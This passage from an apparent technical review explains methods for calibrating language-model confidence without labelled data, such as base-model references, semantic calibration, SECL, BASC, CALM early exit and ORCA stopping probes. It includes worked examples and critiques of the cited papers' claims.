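In their example, the strong model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of the cases and a 70% chance in the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model always says 50%. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments double, so the strong model's probabilities are too low on average. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, changes them to 20% and 80%. This reduces the mean squared error by 0.01 for any true rates in the two groups that average 50%.

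The method works only if the two models' probabilities contradict each other in this way. Kong and colleagues prove that if both sets of probabilities could be calibrated at once, no adjustment can guarantee an improvement without labels. They tested the method on three families of eight-billion-parameter language models, using each original model as the reference for the version trained further to follow instructions. On common multiple-choice benchmarks, the method reduced the expected calibration error by more than 40%. The guarantee weakens if the reference model is miscalibrated, and checking its calibration requires labels.

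### The assumptions compared

| Method | Source | Assumption in place of labels | Cost if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labels | Flechsig and Pilz | The model's accuracy on the new data is known | The guarantee falls by one percentage point for each extra point of error |
| Self-labels after a change in the data | Siahkali and colleagues | Class proportions stay the same and inputs move a limited distance | Coverage can fall below the stated bound with no change in set size |
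| Label weights | Mazuelas | The labelled training data come from the same source as the new data | The weights describe the wrong population, so the threshold can be too low or too high |
| Noise model, normal noise | Everink and colleagues | The instrument and the noise level are known | Overestimating the noise can make the sets far too small |
| Noise model, light-counting sensors | Tamo Amougou and colleagues | The instrument and the strength of the noise are known | The estimated errors are biased, so coverage can miss the target |
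| Calibrated reference | Kong and colleagues | A second model's probabilities are calibrated | The adjusted probabilities can be worse than the original ones |

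## How well do a language model's own signals track its errors?

Kong and colleagues assumed that language models are calibrated before they are tuned to follow instructions. This assumption is reasonable for next-token predictions, because training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

### What the training loss rewards

Next-token training uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose only two tokens can follow "On the way home she bought", and writers choose "flowers" 70% of the time and "bread" 30% of the time. If the model gives "flowers" a probability of q, its average loss is

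L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

With q = 0.5, the loss is 0.69. With q = 0.9, it is 0.76, because the loss falls a little when the writer chose "flowers" but rises a lot when the writer chose "bread". The slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. With any number of tokens, the loss is likewise lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers choose each token.

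This minimum assumes that the loss averages over everything people might write, but training uses a limited sample of text. A large enough model can memorise the sample and give each recorded token a probability near 100%, which lowers the training loss but makes the model overconfident on new text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why this affects language models less than image classifiers. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training as the held-out loss gets worse. Even so, good calibration on one kind of text doesn't ensure good calibration on another.

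A low loss also doesn't make a model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct, because the model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. The same answer can be worded in several ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens, so the probability of the first token is a poor measure of how likely the model is to answer "Paris" in some form.

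### Semantic calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (ICLR 2026) defines calibration for answers instead of tokens. Its test has four steps.

1. Sample 50 responses to a question at a temperature of 1.
2. Reduce each response to its answer, so that all the "Paris" sentences count as one. For most maths questions a program extracts the final result, and for factual questions a second language model groups equivalent answers.
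3. Take the most common answer. Its share of the 50 responses is the semantic confidence.
4. Check that answer against the reference answer.

A language model's semantic confidence on a question is the share of its sampled answers that agree with the most common one. The model is semantically calibrated if that answer is right 70% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels.

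Next-token training doesn't explicitly target this property, but the researchers argue that it can emerge anyway. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Scaling down the probability of every wording of its top answer until they total 60% would lower its average loss by about 0.02 per answer. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

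A language model would have to make the adjustment one token at a time. In the example, it would multiply each next token's probability by 1 − 0.357g and rescale, where g is the chance that a response continuing with that token ends in the top answer. Suppose the top answer is Paris. The token "Paris" has g = 1, so its probability falls by 14%, while "Rome" has g = 0, so its probability rises by a third. The token "The" leaves the answer open, so it has g = 0.7 and its probability stays the same. The model can make this correction only if it can compute, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up at Paris. The argument also assumes that training finds every correction that is easy to learn, and the researchers have proved only weaker versions of this.

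Researchers ran more than 650 tests on four families of models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token in existing text, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered directly. Whether they answered in one word or a full sentence made little difference. Small models answered fewer questions correctly than large ones but were about as well calibrated.

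Models tuned to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which had further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Fine-tuning on examples still uses the log loss, but DPO uses a different loss, which the true probabilities need not minimise.

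Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on maths, even in base models. On GSM8K, the base models' most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 responses, so they were underconfident. The researchers suggest this happens because a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. To test this, they trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict each model's final answers directly from the question. The add-on predicted poorly mainly where the answers came from step-by-step reasoning, and those cases also had high calibration errors.

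This test needs no labels, because the add-on learns the model's answers rather than the correct ones. But it can indicate calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. The researchers expect their theory not to apply to TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had already shown the effect of tuning with calibration curves, which plot accuracy against confidence. Researchers still cite the report as evidence that base models are calibrated on next tokens and that later training can damage that calibration. The curves are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe answers to multiple-choice questions from a model that newer ones have replaced.

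### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a curve to one number. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The table gives an example with 100 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
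|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30% | 7 | 35% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Middle | 30 | 60% | 15 | 50% | 10 points | 3 points |
| High | 50 | 90% | 39 | 78% | 12 points | 6 points |

The ECE is 10 percentage points. With a single bin it would be 8 points, the difference between the average confidence of 69% and the accuracy of 61%, because underconfidence in the low bin would cancel part of the overconfidence elsewhere. A small test, by contrast, inflates the ECE. If a bin holds ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, its accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 14 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero.

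Since calibrated confidence can still be uninformative, researchers also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

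### Matching the base model's confidence

If base models are calibrated and tuned ones are overconfident, a user could correct a tuned model's confidence by comparing it with the base model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with unlabelled multiple-choice questions.

1. Both models give a probability to each answer letter.
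2. The program discards the questions on which their top answers differ.
3. On the remaining questions, it finds the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.
4. It applies this temperature to all of the tuned model's answers. The answers themselves stay the same.

The second step is necessary because the base model's confidence concerns its own answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives its answer 95% while the base model gives that answer 40%. Changing the temperature can't reverse the order of the options, so it can lower the 95% only as far as 50%, and that would take an infinite temperature. Questions like this would push the temperature up and make the tuned model underconfident everywhere. Luo and colleagues state that the same happens with any number of options whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer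 less than an equal share of the probability. This isn't always true with three or more options, because the best temperature also depends on the tuned model's scores for the other options. But in their experiment, the temperature kept rising when they used only questions on which the models disagreed.

They tested the method on MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of its 57 subjects. The average ECE fell from 23.7 to 8.6 points for Gemma-3-12B and from 12.9 to 7.8 for Llama-3-70B. Temperature scaling with true labels, using only a small labelled set for each subject, gave 9.7 and 8.4 points. The base model can come from a different developer than the model being calibrated. On medical exam questions, the base version of Gemma-3-12B reduced the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2 to 7.0 points, and Llama-3-8B, a less well calibrated base model, reduced it to 8.0.

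The method assumes that the base model is calibrated on the questions that remain after step 2, but a model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated on that subset. Two models are more likely to agree on easy questions, so the base model's confidence may be too low on these. The whole approach may fail for reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated in its tests.

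### Training on the model's own check

A program can also ask a model whether its answer is correct and record the probability the model assigns to the word "True". *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* presents SECL, a method that trains the model's stated confidence to match this probability while the model is in use.

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The program averages over the probabilities of the ten digits to get a number between 0.05 and 0.95.
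2. The program asks an unchanged copy of the model whether the answer is correct. It repeats this for the other options, or for four alternative answers if the question has no options.
3. A softmax over these results gives the target confidence. It is high only if the model favours its answer over the alternatives, which corrects for a tendency to call any answer true.
4. If the stated confidence and the target are more than one digit apart, a small weight update moves the stated confidence closer. Each update aims to close half the gap, and counts any gap above 0.15 as 0.15. If the model states 0.90 and the target is 0.30, the update aims for 0.825.

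To save computation, the program trains in bursts of 50 questions. It starts a burst when the entropy of the model's output suggests that the type of question has changed.

The formula printed for the third step can't have produced the reported results. With the temperature the researchers used for Llama 3.1-8B, it never exceeds 0.32 on a question with four options. The model was right 65% of the time, so a target that low couldn't have had the reported ECE of 12 points. The program may have used raw scores where the formula has probabilities.

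The test used 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, the science questions in ARC Challenge, and TruthfulQA. The table compares stated confidence before and after training, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, subjects in reverse order | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
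| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.5 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 25.6 | 5.6 | 14.9 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 25.1 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The ECE fell by 56% to 78%, but the AUROC stayed low and dropped for three of the four models. SECL therefore brought the confidence closer to the average accuracy without doing much to separate right answers from wrong ones. Phi 3.5-Mini was right on 67% of the questions, so a constant confidence of 67% would have given it a Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.25 it had after training. Using the unchanged model's check directly as the confidence gave an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.72, higher than SECL's for all four models.

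SECL trains without labels, but its softmax temperature was chosen using them. The temperature chosen for each model had the lowest ECE of the five reported, and measuring ECE requires labels. For Llama 3.2-3B, the target had an ECE of 6.5 points at the chosen temperature and 24.7 points at the one chosen for Llama 3.1-8B. The method also brought no improvement for Qwen 2.5-3B, whose check was less well calibrated than its stated confidence, and a user without labels could not discover this.

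When the researchers replaced the check with self-consistency over ten samples, the ECE for Llama 3.2-3B rose to 43.2 points. They attribute this to overconfidence in self-consistency, but self-consistency used directly had an ECE of only 9.3 points on the same model, so the training procedure may be partly responsible. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* had more success with a target that combines the two signals. The target for an answer is the sum of the "correct" probabilities of the samples that gave it, divided by the sum for all samples. On GSM8K, training on this target reduced the ECE from 13.7 to 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.4 to 16.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 46.7 to 40.0 for a small DeepSeek model.

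### Agreement between pairs of answers

Measuring self-consistency normally takes many samples per question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* shows that two samples per question are enough if there are many questions. If a model answers "1912" with probability 70%, a second sample will agree with a first answer of "1912" 70% of the time. One comparison gives only a yes or no, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates their average self-consistency. The method, BASC, has four steps.

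1. For each unlabelled question, sample two answers and record whether they agree.
2. Compute a score for the first answer, such as the average probability of its tokens. Alternatively, train a small model to predict agreement from the language model's hidden state.
3. Fit a curve that gives the agreement rate for each score and never falls as the score rises. If four equal groups of questions, from the lowest score to the highest, have agreement rates of 40%, 60%, 50% and 90%, the fit pools the middle two at 55%.
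4. For a new question, generate one answer, compute its score and read the confidence off the curve.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models on two collections of maths questions, and six of these models on three collections of science and factual questions. Each test used 400 questions for calibration and 600 for evaluation. The table shows the average ECE in percentage points and the average AUROC.

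| Confidence signal | ECE, maths | ECE, factual questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 10.2 | 29.3 | 0.66 |
| Confidence the model states | 13.5 | 40.1 | 0.64 |
| BASC on token probability | 4.5 | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| BASC with a trained score | 4.5 | 12.3 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 3.7 | 14.4 | 0.84 |
| Calibration with true labels | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.73 |

BASC removed most of the calibration error without labels. On factual questions, its ECE was lower than that of agreement with 100 samples, although BASC is meant to predict that agreement. This is probably because BASC's scores are coarser, so overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin, as in the example with 100 answers. Agreement with 100 samples had a much higher AUROC, so it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

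The method was less reliable when the questions changed. After calibration on one maths collection, BASC on token probability had an ECE of 14.0 points on the other, compared with 10.1 for the uncorrected probabilities. The trained score did slightly better, at 9.5.

BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee about self-consistency, but not about correctness. At each level of confidence,

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |self-consistency − confidence| + |accuracy − self-consistency|.

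More unlabelled questions can shrink the first term on the right but not the second, which depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

### Confidence that the model states

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) compared three signals that require no training. The researchers put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and later dropped one because its answer was disputed. The first signal was the confidence the model stated with its answer. The second was the model's estimate, when asked afterwards, of how likely the answer was to be correct. The third was the share of three further samples that agreed with the answer.

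Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. The BASC results were the reverse, with stated confidence among the worst signals. The BASC tests used much smaller open models and 100 samples instead of three, so the best signal seems to depend on the model and the number of samples.

The model's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and rephrased the question about their correctness, the confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold as a result. A user who shows answers above 80% and checks the rest by hand would therefore treat some answers differently depending on the prompt.

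In longer texts, stated confidence was less useful for finding errors. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims for short biographies of 20 people and stated its confidence in each. Its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those that Wikipedia contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, so these figures are rough. Still, a reader who saw 83% beside a claim would probably not suspect an error.

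### Consistent errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It is right every time on 80 questions, gives the same wrong answer every time on 15, and varies its answers on the other five. Of the 95 questions it answers consistently, it gets only 84% right. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would not change this, because more samples only measure the model's consistency more precisely.

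In the test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek made nine errors, and for four of them all three further samples repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of Claude's eight errors. At most 94 of DeepSeek's answers had unanimous support, so at least 4% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement was still a sign that an answer was probably right, but requiring unanimity would have missed almost half of DeepSeek's errors.

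The other label-free methods share this weakness. A base model and its tuned version learned from much of the same text, so they can share a misconception. When they do, the method of Luo and colleagues keeps the question as a case of agreement and treats the base model's high confidence as correct. SECL checks an answer with the same model that produced it. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC after SECL's training was 0.45 for Llama 3.2-3B, 0.41 for Phi 3.5-Mini and 0.34 for Gemma 2-2B. All three are below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence than right ones.

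A well-calibrated base model can also make consistent errors, but only a few. Of the answers it gives with 95% semantic confidence, 5% are wrong, and each of these mistakes appears in nearly all of its samples for that question. As with prediction sets, the model's outputs alone can't show whether the share of wrong answers is 5% or closer to 30%.

The researchers could tell that their methods worked only because they had answer keys, which ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all require. Someone who applies these methods to unlabeled questions can see that the confidence has changed, but not whether it has improved. They could find out by checking a random sample of answers by hand. With 200 answers and an accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to detect serious overconfidence.

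The answer key can also contain mistakes, which make a confident right answer look like overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent error, they found that automatic scoring had wrongly rejected four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Claude's. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. Correcting these scores and removing the disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude, and both models then appeared much better calibrated.

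## What can be guaranteed about agreement with the model's own outputs?

A developer doesn't need an answer key if the outcome to be predicted is the answer the model would give after its full computation. The developer can get that answer for any unlabelled prompt by running the model, and the rank proof applies again. The result is a guarantee about agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right.

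This is useful when the full computation takes a lot of resources and a smaller one usually gives the same answer. With sampled tokens, the threshold was known before calibration because the scores and outcomes came from the same probabilities. Here the threshold depends on how well an early signal predicts the final answer, so the unlabelled prompts provide information.

### Stopping inside the network

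A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and on easy inputs the middle layers often give the same answer as the last. In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) added a small classifier after each layer to make an early prediction. A second small classifier estimates how likely that prediction is to match the last layer's, and the program stops at the first layer where this estimate exceeds a threshold.

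Suppose there is one early exit and the user accepts 5% disagreement. The early prediction differs from the final one on 99 of the unlabelled calibration inputs. The program sorts the second classifier's estimates for these 99 and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. On a new input where the two predictions differ, the estimate exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%, by the rank proof. The program therefore returns an early answer that differs from the full model's on at most 5% of all inputs, and usually on fewer. With several exits, the program can divide the 5% among them.

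*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) extended this to generated text. Its system, CALM, decides for each token how many layers to run. One of its confidence scores is the gap between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer, and the program moves on to the next token once this gap reaches a threshold λ. An early exit can change a token and so change everything after it, which is why CALM calibrates on whole outputs. The exchangeable unit is the prompt, and the outcome is the full model's text for that prompt. The guarantee is

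P(E[D(Y_early, Y_full)] ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where D measures how different two texts are on a scale from 0 to 1. The outer probability is over calibration sets. With ε = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets yield a threshold whose average difference on future prompts is at most δ.

The threshold comes from a method called Learn then Test, which requires independent prompts from one source.

1. List the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
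2. For each one in turn, generate both versions of the text for n prompts and compute their average difference, Ê.
3. Compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the true average difference is too large. For Ê below δ, a simple choice is exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²).
4. Continue while the p-value is at most ε, and use the last threshold that passed.

With 1,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a threshold passes if Ê is at most 0.061. Testing many thresholds needs no further correction, because the program can select an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most ε. If no threshold passes, the program runs every layer, so its output agrees with the full model's by definition.

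Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on a version of T5, a now outdated Google model, with eight layers for generating text. The table gives the average number of layers used per token and the estimated speed-up.

| Requirement | News summaries | English to French | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the full output at most 0.1 | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
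| Difference from the full output at most 0.25 | 2.62 layers, 2.57× | 1.76 layers, 2.83× | 1.03 layers, 1.88× |
| Loss against reference texts at most 0.05 above the full model's | 1.73 layers, 3.53× | 1.96 layers, 2.73× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |

Only the last row requires reference texts. For summaries, it allowed the largest savings, because a summary can differ a lot from the full model's and still be as close to the reference as the full model's is. Requiring agreement with the full model rules out such summaries.

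### From agreement to truth

For questions with one right answer, we can relate agreement with the full model to correctness. Let α be the probability that the answer produced with less computation differs from the full model's, and β the probability that the full model's answer is wrong.

The low-compute answer can be wrong only if it differs from the full model's answer or the full model is wrong. The probabilities of these two events add up, as with self-labelled prediction sets, so the low-compute answer's error rate is at most α + β. It is also at least β − α, because the low-compute answer can be right where the full model is wrong only if the two answers differ.

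Suppose the full model is wrong on 150 of 1,000 questions, and a version that uses less compute gives a different answer on 50. The low-compute version makes 200 errors if all 50 changes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and 100 if they all correct a mistake. So an agreement rate of 95% is compatible with any error rate from 10% to 20%, and with perfect agreement the error rate would still be 15%.

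The 2021 paper contains a slightly stronger claim, that 1 − ε agreement preserves at least a 1 − ε share of the full model's performance. In the example, accuracy would be at least 0.95 × 85% = 80.75%. But accuracy can fall to 80% in the worst case, so the claim needs an extra assumption about where the disagreements fall.

A developer can't estimate β from unlabelled data, so they have to assume a value or check a sample of answers. They could use the same sample to measure the lower-compute version's errors directly, which would avoid the worst-case sum. But if they measure β, they can use one estimate for every lower-compute version of the same model and set each version's threshold with unlabelled prompts.

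Defining the outcome as a majority vote over many samples doesn't remove β either. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" because it makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 55% of the time, a vote of 101 samples is right only about 16% of the time. On 6.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a collection of competition math problems, the model tested in the paper gave the correct answer at least once, but a more frequent wrong answer won the vote.

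Recent systems use the same target to choose between two models. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) lets a fast model answer unless it seems too uncertain, in which case the question goes to a slower "thinking" model. On MATH-500, with a 3% limit on the loss relative to the thinking model, it sent 21.48% of the questions to that model and saved 37.61% of the tokens. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defends this target by adding the thinking model's own loss, as in the α + β bound, and by arguing that the goal is to save computation, not to improve the thinking model. This defense is reasonable for a developer who already trusts the thinking model.

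Like coverage guarantees, these limits hold only on average. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that they don't restrict the loss within any particular group of questions.

### A new response to the same question

In *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, the outcome is one more response to a question the model has already answered several times. The prediction set consists of every possible response similar enough to the earlier ones.

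The score measures how unusual a response is. A separate program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction. For m responses, the score of response i is

1 − √(Σⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ) / √m,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between responses i and j, and the sum includes i itself. Suppose three of four responses have the same embedding and the fourth is at right angles to them. Each of the three scores 1 − √3/2, or 0.13, and the fourth scores 0.50. These scores would be the same if the three were wrong and the fourth right.

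Responses to different questions aren't directly comparable, so the exchangeable unit is a batch containing all the responses to one question. The proof assumes that the batches are independent draws from one source and that the order of the responses within a batch doesn't matter. The program scores each calibration response against the others in its batch and pools the scores. With J calibration batches, it sets the threshold so that a share of at most ((J + 1)α − 1)/J of the pooled scores exceeds it. With 59 batches and α = 0.1, this share is 5/59, or 8.5%. It is below 10% because the calculation treats the new batch as if all its scores exceeded the threshold, much as the "+ 1" counts the new example as a miss. The theorem then gives

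P(new response ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α.

A second version resamples the scores within each batch to make the threshold more stable, and the researchers prove the same guarantee for it.

The theorem does not cover factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately. They used four collections of questions, with 16 to 150 responses per question, and calibrated on all questions except the one they were testing. They defined a response's severity as one minus the similarity between its start and the closest reference answer. The typical severity was higher among the responses the filter removed than among those it kept, with a median difference of 0.05 to 0.21 across six settings.

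These gains are weak evidence that the filter catches factual errors. The researchers had made 25% to 40% of the responses noise, including gibberish, off-topic text and strings of emoji. A filter can lower the average severity by removing some of these without detecting any plausible mistakes. Coverage also limits how much noise the filter can remove. If 25% of the responses are noise and the filter keeps 95% of all responses, at least four-fifths of the noise remains.

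Coverage was close to the target in four settings but averaged only 88.98% on NQ-Open, a collection of short factual questions, where the target was 95%. The researchers attribute this to small batches of similar answers, which produce nearly tied scores, but the theorem holds for batches of any size, with or without ties. A more likely cause is that the experiment, as they describe it, combined quantiles from separate batches, while the algorithm in the proof takes one quantile of all the pooled scores.

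The paper's other method, conformal alignment, uses reference answers in the calibration itself. It looks for a level of strictness at which the responses that pass the filter meet a chosen standard, such as having fewer severe errors than the removed ones. It finds the lowest level that works for each calibration batch and takes a conformal quantile of these levels. Checking the standard requires reference answers to measure severity, but applying the filter afterwards requires no labels.

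The proof for conformal alignment requires that a batch which meets the standard at one level also meets it at every stricter level. The researchers' main standard doesn't always have this property, although they state that it does. That standard compares the average severity of the worst responses in the removed and kept groups. Suppose four responses, ordered from least to most typical, have severities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and we average the worst half of each group, rounding up. Removing the first response gives averages of 0.9 for the removed group and 0.2 for the kept group, a gap of 0.7. Removing the first three gives 0.5 and 0.3, a gap of 0.2. If the standard requires a gap of 0.5, the batch meets it with one response removed but fails at the stricter level, with three removed, so the theorem doesn't cover this standard.

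### When to stop reasoning

Reasoning models often keep writing intermediate steps after reaching the answer they will eventually give. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to decide from the model's hidden states when to stop. One probe predicts whether the current answer is correct, and another predicts whether it matches the answer the model would give after using its full budget of steps.

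In one example, a model reached the right answer to a maths problem at step 38 of 48, and the predicted probability of a match was 0.72. The probability fell to 0.48 while the model checked its work and rose to 0.99 when the model returned to the same answer at step 41.

Agreement is easier to guarantee than correctness because a program can always achieve it by letting the model finish. Some problems remain unsolved however long the model works, so no stopping threshold can guarantee a low rate of wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that the correctness probe was overconfident on test data that included unsolvable problems, while the agreement probe was better calibrated. Targeting agreement also lets the program stop early on problems the model can't solve, because an early answer that matches the model's final answer counts as a success even when both are wrong.

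*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a system called ORCA, whose probe changes while the model reasons. At each step, the probe computes a score between 0 and 1 from the hidden state. If the score is below the threshold, the program adjusts the probe slightly towards a score of 0 for that step, which requires no labels, and continues. The probe adapts to what unfinished reasoning looks like on this problem, so that a real change stands out. The program resets the probe before each new problem, so the whole procedure, including the adjustments, treats every problem the same way.

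The exchangeable unit is therefore a whole problem, and Learn then Test can set the stopping threshold. In the label-free mode, the outcome is the full-budget answer, and a loss occurs if the answer at the stopping point differs from it. The guarantee is

P(r(λ*) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where r(λ*) is the loss rate on new problems with the chosen threshold λ*. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 1,000 independent calibration problems, a threshold passes if at most 84 of them show a loss.

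Each label-free target comes from comparing one intermediate answer with the final answer of the same chain. The abstract calls these targets "self-consistency labels", but they don't involve a vote over repeated samples. The table gives the share of reasoning steps saved and the error rate for results based on hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test problems | Calibrated with true labels | Calibrated with full-budget answers |
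|---|---|---|
| Same source as calibration | 47.5% saved, 11.0% errors | 40.7% saved, 9.6% errors |
| MATH-500 | 63.7% saved, 2.3% errors | 55.5% saved, 1.2% errors |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% saved, 30.0% errors | 59.8% saved, 31.8% errors |

On problems from the same source, a fixed probe saved 38.0% with true labels and 34.5% without them, so updating the probe helped in both modes. The 11.0% error rate is slightly above the 10% limit, which chance could explain in a test of this size. The guarantee doesn't cover the other two rows, because those problems come from different sources. On the science questions, the error rate was about three times the limit, and a user without labels could not have detected this from the savings.

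The 9.6% is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues define an error as stopping while the answer is still incorrect, but the label-free calibration limits disagreement with the full-budget answer. They don't say whether they used that definition instead for the label-free results. The calibration should produce disagreement near 10%, but the rate of wrong answers could be higher or lower.

The reported error rates also exclude every problem the model never solves, even with its full budget. Zhou and colleagues argue that these problems are uninformative about when to stop, since the answer is wrong whenever the model stops. Excluding them makes sense for comparing stopping rules, but a user still receives the wrong answers. The test set had 1,000 problems, and a chart of the savings with true labels covers 902. If the other 98 are the unsolved ones, an error rate of 11.0% on the 902 corresponds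 to about 20% on the whole test set. The α + β bound gives a similar figure, because the permitted disagreement is 10% and β is then at least 9.8%.

Even this figure may be too low, because the labels are cumulative. Once the model has reached the right answer, every later step counts as correct, even if the model has since switched to a wrong one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, stopped models at random points and found that answers switched between right and wrong more often than randomness in text generation would explain. If ORCA's label-free mode also uses cumulative labels, a problem counts as agreement when any answer before the stopping point matched the final one. The guarantee would then apply to the cumulative labels, and the answer the user receives could differ from the full-budget answer more than 10% of the time.

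The savings also depend on which model wrote the reasoning. In these experiments, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains of reasoning, and Qwen2.5-32B supplied only the hidden states used by the probe. Zhou and colleagues state that text must be generated the same way in calibration and in later use. A developer who wanted to stop Qwen's own reasoning early would have to generate new chains with Qwen and calibrate again, which would take computation but no labels.
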